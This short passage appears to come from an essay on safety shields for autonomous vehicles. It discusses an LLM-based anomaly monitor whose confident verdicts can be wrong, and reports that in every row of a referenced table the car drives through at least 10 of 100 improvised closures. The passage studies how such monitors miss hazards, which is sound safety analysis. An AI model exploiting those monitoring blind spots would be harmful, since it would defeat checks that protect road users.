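Designers of a shield that treats flags as evidence need to know how often the flags are right. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a monitor that gives a confidence score with each verdict, but a model can be highly confident in a wrong verdict. Someone would have to measure the monitor's error rates on real streets, with enough improvised closures in the test to show how many it misses. In all four rows of the table, the car drives through at least 10 of the 100 closures even though the shield enforces its rule perfectly.
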